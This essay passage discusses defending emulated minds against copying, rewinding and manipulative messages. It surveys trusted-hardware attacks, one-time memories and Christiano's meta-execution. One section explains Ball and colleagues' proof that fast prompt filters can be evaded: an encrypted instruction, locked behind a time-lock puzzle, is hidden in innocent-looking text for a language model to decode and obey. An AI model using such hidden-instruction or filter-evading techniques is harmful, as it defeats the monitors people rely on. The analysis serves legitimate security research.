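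How often the program checks the counter also matters. *The Real Menace of Cloning Attacks on SGX Applications* (Briongos, Karame and colleagues, 2026) examined 72 applications and found 14 that a malicious host could clone. Three of those 14 used a counter that prevented rollback. Such a counter stops the host from loading an old save, but as *No Forking Way* (2023) explains, the host can still start two instances from the latest save and give them different inputs before either saves again. Christiano's design avoids this because the chip signs every input before the woman receives it. If the program checked the counter only once an hour to save time, the host could run thousands of copies with different letters in that hour.

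Software can also be rewound when it moves to another computer without its counter. *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) describes an attack in which the new machine's counter starts from one, so the software accepts an old state that it saved when the original counter was at one. If an emulated mind moved to another computer, its current counter value would have to move with it.

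### Devices that reveal one of two secrets

Christiano's second remedy needs simpler hardware. Each device holds two secrets and reveals whichever one the user asks for, but never both. The manufacturer gives each device a serial number n, and the two secrets are the manufacturer's signatures on (n, 0) and (n, 1). Anyone can check these signatures, but only the manufacturer can make them.

At any moment the woman has a list of 100 devices that the host must use for her next step. The step works like this:

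1. The host supplies the input and the serial numbers of 100 new devices for the following step.
2. The controller applies a cryptographic hash function, which turns any data into a short, unpredictable string of bits. It gives the host a 100-bit string and waits.
3. The host uses each bit to decide whether to ask the corresponding device on her current list for secret 0 or secret 1.
4. The controller checks all 100 secrets and only then gives her the input.

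Suppose there are four devices. The host has already delivered letter A, whose string was 0110, and now wants to rewind the emulated person and try letter B, whose string is 0011.

| Device | Secret used for letter A | Secret needed for letter B | Can the host supply it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes, it already has it |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | yes, it already has it |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | no |

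Devices 2 and 4 have each revealed the wrong secret for letter B and will not reveal the other. One such mismatch is enough to stop the host.

Four devices would be far too few in practice, because they allow only 16 possible strings. The host could reword letter B until its string was also 0110, which would take about 16 attempts. With 100 devices, matching a string the host has already used would take about 2^100 attempts, or roughly 10^30.

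But the host's job is much easier if it writes many letters before delivering any and looks for two with the same string. N letters make about N²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−100, so a match becomes likely at around 2^50 letters, or 10^15. A thousand processors that each compute a billion hashes per second would hash that many letters in about 19 minutes. The host could then deliver one letter, rewind her and deliver the other, using the same 100 secrets both times.

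The host could also do this repeatedly. If the string depends only on the input and the new serial numbers, a matching pair at each of 30 consecutive steps would give the host 2^30 (about a billion) different histories to try. Finding the 30 pairs would take less than ten hours.

This attack requires the host to compute the hash freely. If the controller mixed a secret key into the hash, the host would have to run the slow controller for every attempt. Using 256 devices per step would also work, because finding a match would then take about 2^128 attempts. Extra devices also help if some are faulty. A host that could extract both secrets from 40 of the 100 devices would need only the other 60 bits to match, which would take about 2^30 attempts.

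Cryptographers call such a device a one-time memory. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum introduced it in *One-Time Programs* (2008) to build programs that a user can run on one input of their choice and never again. Software alone can't do this, since anyone can copy it and run it again. The device performs no computation. It has to protect a single bit that records whether it has been used, and it must not leak the unrevealed secret. They argue that a shielded processor is harder to trust because it uses its secret key at every step, so one leak can compromise its security completely.

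Goldwasser and her colleagues expected these devices to be as cheap and disposable as the radio tags in clothing. They would need to be, because an emulated person receiving one input per minute would use up 144,000 of them a day.

Cryptography Engineering's *One-Time Programs* (2022) says that the hardware that one-time programs need doesn't exist, which is probably why they haven't caught on. Researchers have built substitutes from trusted execution environments, but *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) notes that others have carried out replay attacks on them.

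### A secret that cannot be copied

Christiano's third remedy avoids having to trust a manufacturer by relying on the fact that nobody can copy an unknown quantum state. He had considered a simpler problem of the same kind in *Locking phones with quantum bits* (2018), which is about protecting a phone when a thief has only 10,000 four-digit PINs to try.

The scheme uses 100 mathematical functions, each of which gives the same output for two different inputs. A small quantum computer holds a superposition of the two inputs, a single quantum state that combines both. Measuring it reveals one input and destroys the other, and finding both is infeasible. The quantum computer can perform a different measurement to prove that it still holds the superposition.

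The controller knows the secret. Before each step, it sends encrypted instructions that make the quantum computer irreversibly turn the old secret into a new one, and it asks for proof that this has happened. A rewound copy of the woman would need the old secret, which no longer exists. If she wanted to create a second copy, the controller could stretch the 100 secrets into 400, use 200 of them to check that this had worked, and give each copy 100 of the rest.

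Christiano gives this idea "at least 85% odds" of working. He also calls it vague and says an expert would need to spend some time on the step that proves the change is irreversible.

The scheme would fail against an attacker who could run the woman's entire home in superposition, because he could undo the whole step, including the change of secret. Christiano expects that quantum computers with quadrillions of quantum bits will eventually exist, and they would make this possible. Replacing the secret regularly would at least stop such an attacker from reviving her old snapshots, though he could still make many copies of her as she was at that point. In the meantime, every new input would require a quantum computer on site or a delay while the host contacted one elsewhere.

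Research on quantum one-time programs faces the same difficulty. If a program gives a definite answer, its user can read the answer while barely disturbing the quantum state, then undo the calculation and try another input. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2024) recalls a proof that the strongest kind of one-time program is impossible even with quantum techniques, except in trivial cases. Weaker kinds are possible, including one for a digital signature scheme that involves randomness. *Powerful Primitives in the Bounded Quantum Storage Model* (Barhoush and Salvail, 2023) constructs one-time programs by assuming that the attacker has limited quantum memory. Christiano similarly assumes a limit on the attacker's quantum computer, so his protection would last only as long as that limit did.

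### How trusted hardware has fared

A host physically possesses its chips, so the first two remedies need hardware that can resist physical attacks by its owner. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks showing that current server processors can't. Each used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot and lets the attacker observe all the data passing through.

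The first two attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers that cost between $50 and $1,000, according to Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025). Intel says that WireTap could only read encrypted memory, while Battering RAM could also change memory that SGX was meant to protect.

The third attack, *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), worked on newer memory and on the latest protection from both Intel and AMD. The researchers built their equipment from second-hand parts for less than $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the cost of such a setup at about $170,000. These processors encrypt the same data in the same way every time, so an eavesdropper can gradually build a dictionary of what the encrypted values mean. The researchers used such a dictionary to recover the key that an Intel machine uses to prove that it is running genuine protected software. They could then forge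 this proof for software running without protection.

Earlier versions of SGX resisted this kind of eavesdropping and the replay of old memory. When Intel moved SGX to servers, it dropped those protections to expand the protected memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte.

AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no fix for these attacks, because its technology was not designed to stop physical attacks. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, Schneier (2025) objects that such hardware is supposed to protect against attackers with physical access. Chuang and colleagues expect the attacks to keep working for the foreseeable future, since Intel has indicated that it can't repair existing processors with an update. They suggest checking that a processor is in a secure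 data centre, but this doesn't protect an emulated person if the attacker runs the data centre.

Some attacks don't require physical access. CacheWarp, a 2023 attack listed in a timeline by Unmitigated Risk, used only software to defeat the integrity protection on AMD's servers.

Christiano's counter chip would be a much smaller target than these processors. It could store its key and count internally, so an interposer would have no memory traffic to watch. But it would still reuse one signing key, and a host that extracted the key could sign any input for any step and rewind the woman at will. The two-secret devices are safer because the host would have to break into many new ones at every step. They still depend on the manufacturer's key, though, and anyone who stole it could forge both secrets for every device.

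### Backups, deletion and old snapshots

Readers of Christiano's proposal pointed out that protection against replay makes backups almost useless. If the woman's counter stands at 5,001, a backup from step 4,000 will accept only the signed inputs she originally received after that step, in the same order, until it catches up. A friend with a backup and a complete record of those inputs could revive her, but a hostile host would probably have the only record. If the chip itself broke, even a complete record would bring her only as far as the last signed step.

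Chu and colleagues note that a program that can only detect rollback has to stop when it happens, so an attacker can still keep it from running. Their system can recover because it keeps current copies of the disk on other machines, and in most tests this slowed applications by no more than 19 percent. An emulated person has the same problem and could use a similar solution, refusing to run another step until several independent hosts had confirmed that they held the person's latest encrypted state.

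Burke and colleagues instead allow some rollbacks. Their system checks each request against a policy and records who made the request and why in a log that nobody can secretly alter. A policy for an emulated woman might let three of her friends jointly restore her if her host burned down. In the discussion of *Secure homes for digital people*, one reader considered a similar rule but disliked that the woman would lose everything since the backup, perhaps ten years of her life. The friends could also restore her by mistake, since a host might hide her, claim that she was lost, and end up with two copies.

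None of the three remedies stops the host from deleting her or pausing her forever. The reply, as with the encrypted home, was that an attacker would have no reason to run her in the first place. One critic, still worried about deletion, suggested that a trusted agency could regularly make hosts prove that they were running everyone in their care and held an up-to-date copy of each person.

The protection also doesn't cover snapshots taken before it began. If the woman sets up her quantum secret in March, a host with a snapshot from February can start a thousand copies and let each set up its own secret. Every copy would have good reason to think she was the only one. Christiano thinks, but isn't sure, that extra work could at least stop the owner of such a snapshot from also breaking the protection the woman set up in March. A counter chip added in March would leave the February snapshot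 just as exposed, so the safest time to start is before any host receives a copy.

### A public ledger of copies

Another reader suggested that emulated people could detect copies of themselves using a blockchain, a public record that many computers extend one block at a time. An emulated person would refuse to run unless she could read the blockchain and post to it. She would regularly post her name, a hash of her current state and a pointer to her previous post, then pause until the blockchain had grown by many blocks. If she found too many posts under her name, she would refuse to continue.

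The host could show her a false ledger that left out the other copies. But the false ledger would have to continue from the post she had just made, so the host would need to forge a separate continuation for almost every copy. On many blockchains, adding each block takes a great deal of computing power. Exact copies would escape detection because they would all post the same thing, but they are less useful to an attacker who wants to compare different inputs.

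Some existing software uses a similar approach. Nine of the 72 applications that Briongos and colleagues studied relied on a decentralised ledger to stop a host from showing different versions of events to different users.

A ledger would be too slow to prevent the searches described earlier. Bitcoin, for example, adds a block about every ten minutes, so waiting for six blocks takes about an hour. Between checks, the host could start as many copies as it liked and delete them before their next posts were due. The 50-minute search through 10^8 queries would finish before any copy checked the ledger. The woman could check before accepting each letter, but she would be paused for an hour each time.

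## Screening inputs and splitting them into small pieces

Even if nobody else can copy or rewind an emulated woman, she still has to decide which letters to read. Discarding them all unread would protect her from their contents, but she would lose most of her friends. She could instead have software, a copy of herself or a group of copies handle each letter first.

### Checking the sender and shrinking the message

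The woman's sister can sign letters with a secret key, and the woman's software can check each signature before showing her the letter. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key approved exactly this text, but not that the sister is honest, well informed or free. If the sister is emulated and keeps the key among her own files, a thief who copies her also gets the key and can sign whatever he likes. She could avoid this by keeping the key on a separate chip.

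Signatures don't help with messages from strangers. Christiano imagines a future in which people who want his attention put down a deposit or accept legal liability, and pay if he later concludes that their message was harmful. This could deter attackers even if victims rarely catch them. With a deposit of £50 and a 1 in 100 chance of getting caught, each attempt costs 50p on average, so 10^8 attempts would cost £50 million. But an attacker with a stolen snapshot can test every letter on it and put down a deposit only for the one that works. He also gets the deposit back if the victim never realises that the letter manipulated her.

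She could also limit how much information a message can carry. A strict limit would rule out every computed image, but it would not stop short lies. A small photo contains about 1.2 million bits, which gives an attacker plenty of room for computed changes to the pixels. The lie "Your son is in hospital" needs at most 72 bits, if each word comes from a vocabulary of 20,000, so it could still reach her if she cut the size of her messages by a factor of more than 16,000.

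A stricter limit would be a code book of permitted messages. If Christiano's guess about 10^8 random, non-malicious queries is right, she could fill a book with 100 million messages and let strangers send her only entry numbers. But two messages in a row allow 10^16 combinations, so the guess wouldn't cover a conversation. The book would also contain many ordinary sentences that are harmful when false.

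### Filtering by content

Software can measure how fast a picture flashes, but nobody has a similar measure for dangerous meanings. Christiano expects automated systems to read most of his messages first and tell him what effect the sender intends. A critic asked how they would cope with a sender who orders an AI to befriend Christiano and convert him to some ideology over a long period, while avoiding anything Christiano's filters would flag. Each message from that AI could be pleasant and true.

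A mathematical result also gives reason to doubt that filters can guarantee safety. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some language models, no fast filter that screens prompts before they reach the model can tell harmful prompts from innocent ones. The proof relies on an assumption from cryptography.

In this setting, the people building the filter don't trust the model. They can try as many prompts on the model as they like, but the finished filter doesn't have full access to its inner workings. The filter must run significantly faster than the model, and it must let innocent prompts through, because otherwise it could block everything. The innocent prompts must also vary a lot.

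The attack uses a time-lock puzzle, which hides a message until somebody has done a set amount of computation. The puzzle is to calculate

f(n, r) = r^(2^t) mod n

This means squaring r, keeping the remainder after dividing by n, and doing this t times in all. With n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10, the results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16. Each squaring needs the previous result, so extra processors don't help.

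The attacker has a shortcut because he made n by multiplying two primes, 7 and 11. He divides 2^10 by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, which leaves a remainder of 4, and calculates 2^4 = 16 straight away. In a real puzzle, n is so large that nobody else can find the primes, and the attacker chooses t so that the model has time to finish but the filter doesn't.

The attacker then uses the puzzle's solution as a key to encrypt a harmful instruction, which makes the instruction look like random bits. To hide these bits, he takes a program that writes innocent letters by making random choices, such as between "Dear" and "Hello" or "rainy" and "wet", and uses the encrypted bits to make those choices instead. The resulting letter looks just like the program's other letters. The model recovers the bits from the words, solves the puzzle, decrypts the instruction and obeys it. The filter doesn't have time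 to solve the puzzle, so it can't distinguish this letter from an innocent one. The attack needs varied prompts because a standard form would leave no choices in which to hide the bits.

Ball and colleagues also consider an attacker who shares a secret key with the model. In that case, even a filter much more powerful than the model will fail unless it can break the encryption. Rewriting each prompt before passing it on may not help either. The proof relies on watermarks, hidden signals that show which model wrote a text. If a watermark can survive a certain kind of editing, a hidden instruction can survive it too.

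### Does the proof apply to a mind?

The proof concerns models built to decode these prompts, and Ball and colleagues admit that such a model may be contrived. But they argue that flaws that once seemed artificial to cryptographers have led to real attacks. In 2016, thieves exploited one to steal over $60 million from contracts that run as programs on the Ethereum blockchain.

An emulated woman can't recover coin flips from the word "wet" or square enormous numbers in her head, so she would read the letter only as a letter about Wales. The theorem therefore doesn't show that a fast filter must fail to protect her, unless somebody has secretly modified her or her software to decode such letters.

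The version with a shared key has a closer human counterpart, since people who share memories can write things to each other that nobody else would understand. If an attacker learns from a rewound copy of an emulated woman what nickname her late father used for her, the attacker has something like a secret key. A letter that mentions the nickname would carry a meaning for her that a filter couldn't detect.

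A filter could recognise the danger if it had her memories and a model of how she reacts to them. But the more of this the designers add, the closer the filter comes to being a second copy of her. Ball and colleagues see little point in guarding a language model with an equally powerful filter, because you could use the filter instead, and you would also have to ask what makes the filter safe. An emulated woman might still want such a filter, because a copy of her needs no more computing power than she does and can read a letter so that she doesn't have to.

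### Letting a copy read the letter first

Hanson describes a device that could limit the damage if the letter corrupts the copy. Two emulated people each send a short-lived copy into what he calls a safe. Inside, one copy can tell the other any secret, but only one bit of information comes out, such as a yes or a no. This lets one person show another that "you'd agree with me if I could tell you what I know." Hanson's examples concern secrets, such as how leaders could use safes to reassure wary citizens. Using a safe to screen hostile letters extends his idea.

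An emulated woman could use the safe in two ways. She could ask the copy whether to read the letter. If the copy said yes, she would read the whole letter, so the safe would protect her only if the copy could still recognise an attack after reading it. Or she could ask the copy a question such as "Should I lend this man money?" and never read the letter herself. A corrupted copy could then give her one bad answer, but it couldn't pass on the argument that had corrupted it.

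A one-bit answer is too small to carry a picture or a speech, but a series of them can leak a secret. Suppose a letter persuades the copy to answer yes if the first digit of the woman's PIN is 5 or more, and the attacker can tell from her behaviour which answer the copy gave. A four-digit PIN has 10,000 possible values, and each answer can halve the number that remain, so 14 letters are enough to find the PIN. The woman could limit how many letters she tests from each sender, but an attacker could write under several names.

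The timing of the answer can also leak information. If the copy may answer at any second within an hour, its choice of second can carry almost 12 bits, so even a single-letter answer could reveal nearly the whole PIN. The safe should always release the answer after exactly an hour.

### What a test copy would miss

A test copy would easily reveal an attack that works fast and leaves obvious damage, such as a seizure or a panic. Repeated trials, which help an attacker who can rewind her, would also help screeners detect an attack that works only some of the time. If a letter harms one reader in ten, testing it on 44 independent copies would reveal the danger with 99 percent probability.

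More copies don't help if the letter reliably convinces its readers that it is harmless, because they would all recommend it. The woman could have a second copy, who hasn't seen the letter, question the first copy and compare the answers with those the first copy gave before reading. The letter may have corrupted the first copy, whose answers could then corrupt the second. Allowing only short answers to fixed questions would reduce this risk.

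A slow-acting manipulation could also pass the screening. A letter might make the woman slightly suspicious of her sister, so that six months later she believes a forged accusation. An hour after reading the letter, the copy would report feeling fine. A fast copy could live with the letter for a year overnight, but it would have to spend that year in a sealed room, without the sister or the forged accusation, and the isolation might harm it more than the letter would.

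Testing each letter on a new copy of the woman can catch attacks that arrive in several parts, because the copy remembers every letter she has already accepted. If the third letter is dangerous only to someone who has read the first two, the test would reveal that. It wouldn't reveal what happens when the attacker follows up with a phone call or a bribe.

An attacker with a snapshot of the woman can also run the whole test in advance and send only a letter that passed. She could make this harder by choosing some of the questions at random. If the host is the attacker, the safe protects her only if he can neither see inside it nor change its answer. The encrypted home from *Secure homes for digital people* could prevent both if the test ran inside it, but this would require running another person under encryption.

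### Is it wrong to use a copy this way?

If an emulated mind can suffer, the copy can suffer as much as the original. The procedure exposes the copy to an input that may have been designed to hurt it, and then ends the copy.

Hanson expects emulated people to see the end of a short-lived copy as a part of their life that they choose not to remember, rather than as death. In his scenario, copies who exist for a working day at most do most of the work, and many of their tasks take about an hour. His view of how these copies end has some appeal, because a patient who takes a drug that erases an unpleasant hour from her memory hasn't died, and a woman whose copy ends after an hour still has all her earlier memories and plans.

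But Hanson is forecasting what people will believe in an economy that rewards that belief, which doesn't make it true. The patient also wakes up, whereas nobody wakes up with the copy's experiences. If the copy becomes a separate person once it starts to live a different life, ending it without its agreement looks like killing.

Consent doesn't settle the matter. The copy remembers agreeing to the test, because it was the original woman a moment ago, but it might change its mind after an hour with a terrifying letter. People in medical trials may change their minds too, and they are allowed to leave. If the copy asks to live, the woman outside won't know, because the test returns only one bit, which is too little to convey the request.

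The number of copies makes this worse, since testing ten letters a day on 44 copies each would create and end about 160,000 copies a year. The woman could store the copies instead of deleting them, in the hope that someone will help them later. She could also let them retire to life at a slow speed, which Hanson expects to be very cheap. Either option would weaken the objection to ending them, but each copy would still have had to read a letter.

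### Dividing a letter among many copies

Christiano's security amplification is meant to avoid exposing anyone to the whole letter. It is designed to combine many copies of someone into a group that is harder to attack than any single copy. He proposed it for AI systems trained to imitate human judgment, but he often explains it with copies of himself, so it fits emulated minds quite naturally.

A simple vote would deal with random errors. If three copies each go wrong independently on one day in a million, at least two will go wrong on the same day only about three times in a trillion days. But a vote is useless against a clever argument that would corrupt all three. Christiano therefore proposes giving the copies different pieces of the problem.

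He calls his procedure meta-execution. It stores everything as short messages that can contain pointers to other messages. Each copy sees only a few messages at a time. The copy can follow a pointer, ask a fresh copy a question, or send back an answer. Reading or sending a message uses one unit of a fixed budget, and a copy that runs out must answer immediately.

Suppose the woman receives a letter supposedly from her brother. The sender writes that he has lost his passport in Lisbon, is frightened, and needs £2,000 in a new account tonight, but that she mustn't worry their mother. The first copy sees only "Should we do what [letter] asks, given [what we know]?" It asks a fresh copy what the letter wants. That copy sees two or three sentences as pointers and hands them to other copies. Eventually the first copy learns that the sender wants money quickly, in secret, and in an account that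 her brother has never used. It recommends not paying. No copy has read the whole plea, so the sender has had no chance to work on anyone's sympathy, which is a drawback if he really is her brother and needs help.

### The magic phrase

In Christiano's clearest example, a person fails whenever he sees or thinks of the words "not playing solitaire", and the group has to survive this phrase without knowing that it is dangerous.

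A copy that receives a sentence containing the phrase sees only a list of pointers. Each pointer leads to another copy who has seen one word and can answer questions about it. The group uses these answers to work out the sentence's structure. It might represent the meaning as "[x] has property [y]", where [y] leads to "does not have property [z]", [z] leads to "is currently doing [w]", and the copy who knows about [w] has seen only "solitaire". The group can therefore understand the sentence without any member having read the phrase.

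A copy might still produce the phrase by accident while summarising something. Christiano suggests that copies vary their wording at random, so that an attacker can't control exactly what they write to each other. The attacker would then have to find a situation that makes them write those three words despite their efforts, which should be much harder than writing the words himself. Voting can deal with the phrase if it still turns up occasionally. But Christiano concedes that the method probably can't help if the dangerous phrase is something as common as "one more".

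Reading every message one word at a time would be far too slow. He therefore imagines building the group in layers, with one layer splitting messages into sentences and another splitting sentences into words. His example budget is a billion operations, which at one second each is about 32 years of a person's time.

### When do smaller pieces become safe?

Splitting helps only if the smallest pieces are too simple to contain an attack. Christiano writes this as

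k_A > k_0

where k_A is the complexity of the simplest successful attack on one copy, and k_0 is the complexity of the questions that are too simple to split any further. As before, each extra bit of complexity halves the chance of drawing a question at random. If an attack exists below k_0, the group will eventually hand it to somebody in one piece.

A short question isn't automatically a simple one in this sense. Part of Christiano's random procedure is to pick a large question and then pick one of the pieces that arise in answering it. He does this half of the time. If each large question Q_i has N pieces, the probability µ of drawing a particular piece Q′ is at least

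µ(Q′) ≥ (1 / 2N) × Σ µ(Q_i)

where the sum covers all the large questions that lead to that piece. "When did [a] happen?" could come from a question about whether [a] caused the Great Depression, or whether it was a result of the Spanish flu, or from countless others. This makes it common, and therefore simple.

For example, if 1,024 questions, each with 16 pieces and a complexity of 40 bits, all lead to the same piece, the sum is 1,024 × 2^−40. Dividing it by 32 gives 2^−35, so the piece has a complexity of at most 35 bits. If two more rounds of splitting worked equally well, the complexity would fall to 25 bits, just below the 27 bits that correspond to Christiano's 10^8 random questions.

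If only one question led to the piece, the formula would give 45 bits, which is no improvement. This happens when a piece reveals where it came from. For example, "Is the Lisbon account that Tom mentioned to Mum genuine?" is short but contains most of the information in the letter. With 16 pieces per question, each piece has to lose about 5 bits of information about the original.

Nobody knows whether k_A is greater than k_0. Christiano proposes having people search for simple attacks, but by his figures a team of ten would need about 50 years to try 10^8 questions. He also suggests that his group might need to handle only the billion most common questions, which is ten times the number he feels fairly safe about. These figures illustrate the argument but don't measure how safe anyone would be.

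### Arguments that survive every check

A bad argument is harder to split into pieces than a magic phrase, because somebody eventually has to judge the argument. Christiano hopes that copies can judge it abstractly. One copy asks whether [x] follows from [a] and [b], others check the pieces, and another asks whether the list of steps should have convinced anyone. An argument that relies on emotion or skilful wording would probably lose much of its force this way.

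Christiano also describes how this could fail. An argument might convince the woman, then a copy who examines how she was convinced, then a copy who examines that examination, and so on, so that adding more layers would never expose it. He finds it hard to think of an example and isn't sure that such an argument should count as an attack, since it would come close to convincing her for reasons she endorses.

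A shared false belief could have a very similar effect. If the woman wrongly believes that nobody can forge her bank's signature, all her copies believe it too, and copies at every level will accept a forged letter from the bank. Their reasoning will be sound apart from that premise, which none of them questions. A group that included her sister might do better, because her sister may not share the belief.

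Christiano offers more help against broken intuitions, such as the panic that a strange thought experiment about torture might cause. The group can give different copies many variations of the thought experiment and check whether they all react the same way. It can also treat the reaction as one piece of evidence instead of obeying it. These are sensible precautions for anybody, but they fail if every variation produces the same bad intuition.

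### A group can be corrupted when its members are not

In *Prize for probable problems*, Christiano (2018) offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his broader approach to AI safety was doomed. Eric Langlois won $3,000 for an objection to meta-execution. He accepted that limiting each copy to a small view might protect it, but argued that the group would still be vulnerable.

Langlois pointed out that copies passing messages to each other can carry out any computation, given enough time. A letter could contain a long list of symbols and a table of rules, such as "if the first symbol is 1, delete it and write 01 at the end". One copy reads a symbol, another looks up the rule, and a third changes the list. Each step is harmless, but after a million steps the list might contain instructions to empty the woman's bank account, and the group might pass them on as its answer. NSO's computer made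 of drawing commands worked in much the same way, but its parts were Apple's software rather than honest copies.

Copies could refuse to follow rules that they find in letters, but Langlois suspects that any group able to answer general questions could still run arbitrary programs. He notes that engineers often build such systems by accident. William Saunders added that showing each copy only a small piece makes the problem worse, because someone who saw the whole letter would wonder why it contained a table of rules, but a copy who sees one symbol has nothing to be suspicious about.

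A group can also go wrong without an attacker. Christiano gives the example of copies who ask what a person wants and then what would best achieve it. If the first answer is "She wants to be safe", the second might be "Stop all her letters, including her sister's, and don't let her change the settings." Both questions sound reasonable, but nobody has asked whether she would object. Christiano thinks the copies would need to understand this danger in advance, because being sensible wouldn't be enough.

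### Skills that splitting destroys

Wei Dai raised a different problem, using translation as his example. A bilingual person can translate a sentence without being able to explain how. She can use this skill only when she sees the whole sentence, so a group in which nobody sees it loses the skill. Christiano accepted this. His group would translate worse with each layer of splitting, and might eventually know no French and have to look up every word in a dictionary.

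Christiano hoped that a group with few skills could still learn what it needed from outside. Dai replied that understanding a request is itself a skill, like translation. If the woman's sister writes "Don't worry about Sunday", she may be kind, hurt or sarcastic, and a reader needs the rest of the letter and years of acquaintance to know which. A group that reads one phrase at a time would take her literally and might not notice another meaning. Learning from outsiders brings back the original problem. If the group shows an outside expert the whole letter, the letter may corrupt the expert, and if it shows only fragments, the expert can't use the skill the group needs. Dai's criticism won $5,000, the largest share of the prize.

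Splitting also makes mistakes hard to find, because no copy in Christiano's group may read a finished sentence. Someone checking translation software, by contrast, can read the sentence, see that it makes no sense, and look for the step that went wrong.

There is little evidence that any of this works. Christiano tried meta-execution on programming tasks for part of a summer and became more optimistic about the idea, but was unsure whether it was practical. He later added a note to his original proposal saying that the basic approach still seemed plausible, but that meta-execution on its own clearly can't work. A reader later searched an online forum where people had debated these ideas and found only one passing mention of them in three years. Another reader replied that the plan amounts to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved people, which wouldn't necessarily behave well itself.

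### Answers for a group, but no life for a person

Security amplification would protect the answers a group gives. This could help an emulated woman decide whether to sign a contract or pay a stranger, because the group could examine the papers and report one bit, as in Hanson's safe. A wrong answer could still cost her money, but she would not have read anything written to manipulate her.

Splitting inputs into small pieces would not let an emulated person read a love letter, watch a play or argue with her sister over dinner. Fifty copies of her who each read one line of the letter have not, even together, experienced the letter, and she gets only their report that somebody is fond of her. To experience it herself, she has to read the whole letter, which exposes her own mind to any attack it contains.
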